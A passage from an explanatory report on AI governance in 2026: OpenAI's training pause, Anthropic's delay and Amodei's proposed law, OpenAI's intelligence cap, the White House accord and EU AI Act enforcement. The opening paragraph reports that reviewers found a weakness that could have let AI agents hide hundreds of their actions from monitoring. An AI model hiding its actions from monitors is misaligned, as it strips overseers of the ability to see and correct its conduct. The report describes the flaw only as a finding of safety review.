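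The pause therefore changed the company's behaviour and led to repairs, but outsiders had limited means of checking those repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

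### Anthropic's delay and its proposals for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following.

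Nine months after it dropped its pledge, Anthropic did something close to what the pledge had required. This is some evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But smaller research projects continued, and the delay was only six weeks, about a third of the time AI's abilities take to double if they double every four months. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, but that decision is also Anthropic's to make.

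Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. A longer Chinese version of the report, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, sets out his proposals. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and a regulator could block its release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks.

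He also proposed that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Even if the research took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year. Somebody would have to check what the models were doing inside each company, which is harder than measuring a gas in the air. Evaluators embedded in the companies might be able to do this.

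OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal for a movable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI also said its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

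Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to write rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas AI is being debated in public. A slowdown could also help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce the need for the chips his company sells. These interests are good reasons to examine the details of any proposal. Amodei's leaves an important detail to a regulator, who would decide how powerful a model must be before the rules apply.

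Companies that try to slow down together without a law also face a legal obstacle, because competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Governments can remove this obstacle, so companies' ability to slow down together depends partly on what legislators are willing to do.

### The White House accord and European law

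The American government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and review by independent directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

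The accord had become more specific by December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement as promising only that they "will aim to" have independent directors review their compliance by the same date. The first evidence of the accord's effect will be whether the companies hire the auditors, what the auditors can inspect and whether they publish anything.

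American companies still have to obey existing laws. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can demand documents and testimony, and a company could leave the accord more easily than it could refuse those demands. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

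The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American companies that sell in Europe. Like the trade rules for CFCs, they give foreign producers a reason to comply, though a company could choose not to offer a model there.

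Six days before those powers took effect, the EU postponed other parts of the same law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, explains that duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The duties for programs like these were originally due to apply from August 2026. Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. That argument is reasonable, but the delay also gives companies another 16 months to build businesses around systems that regulators may later want to change.
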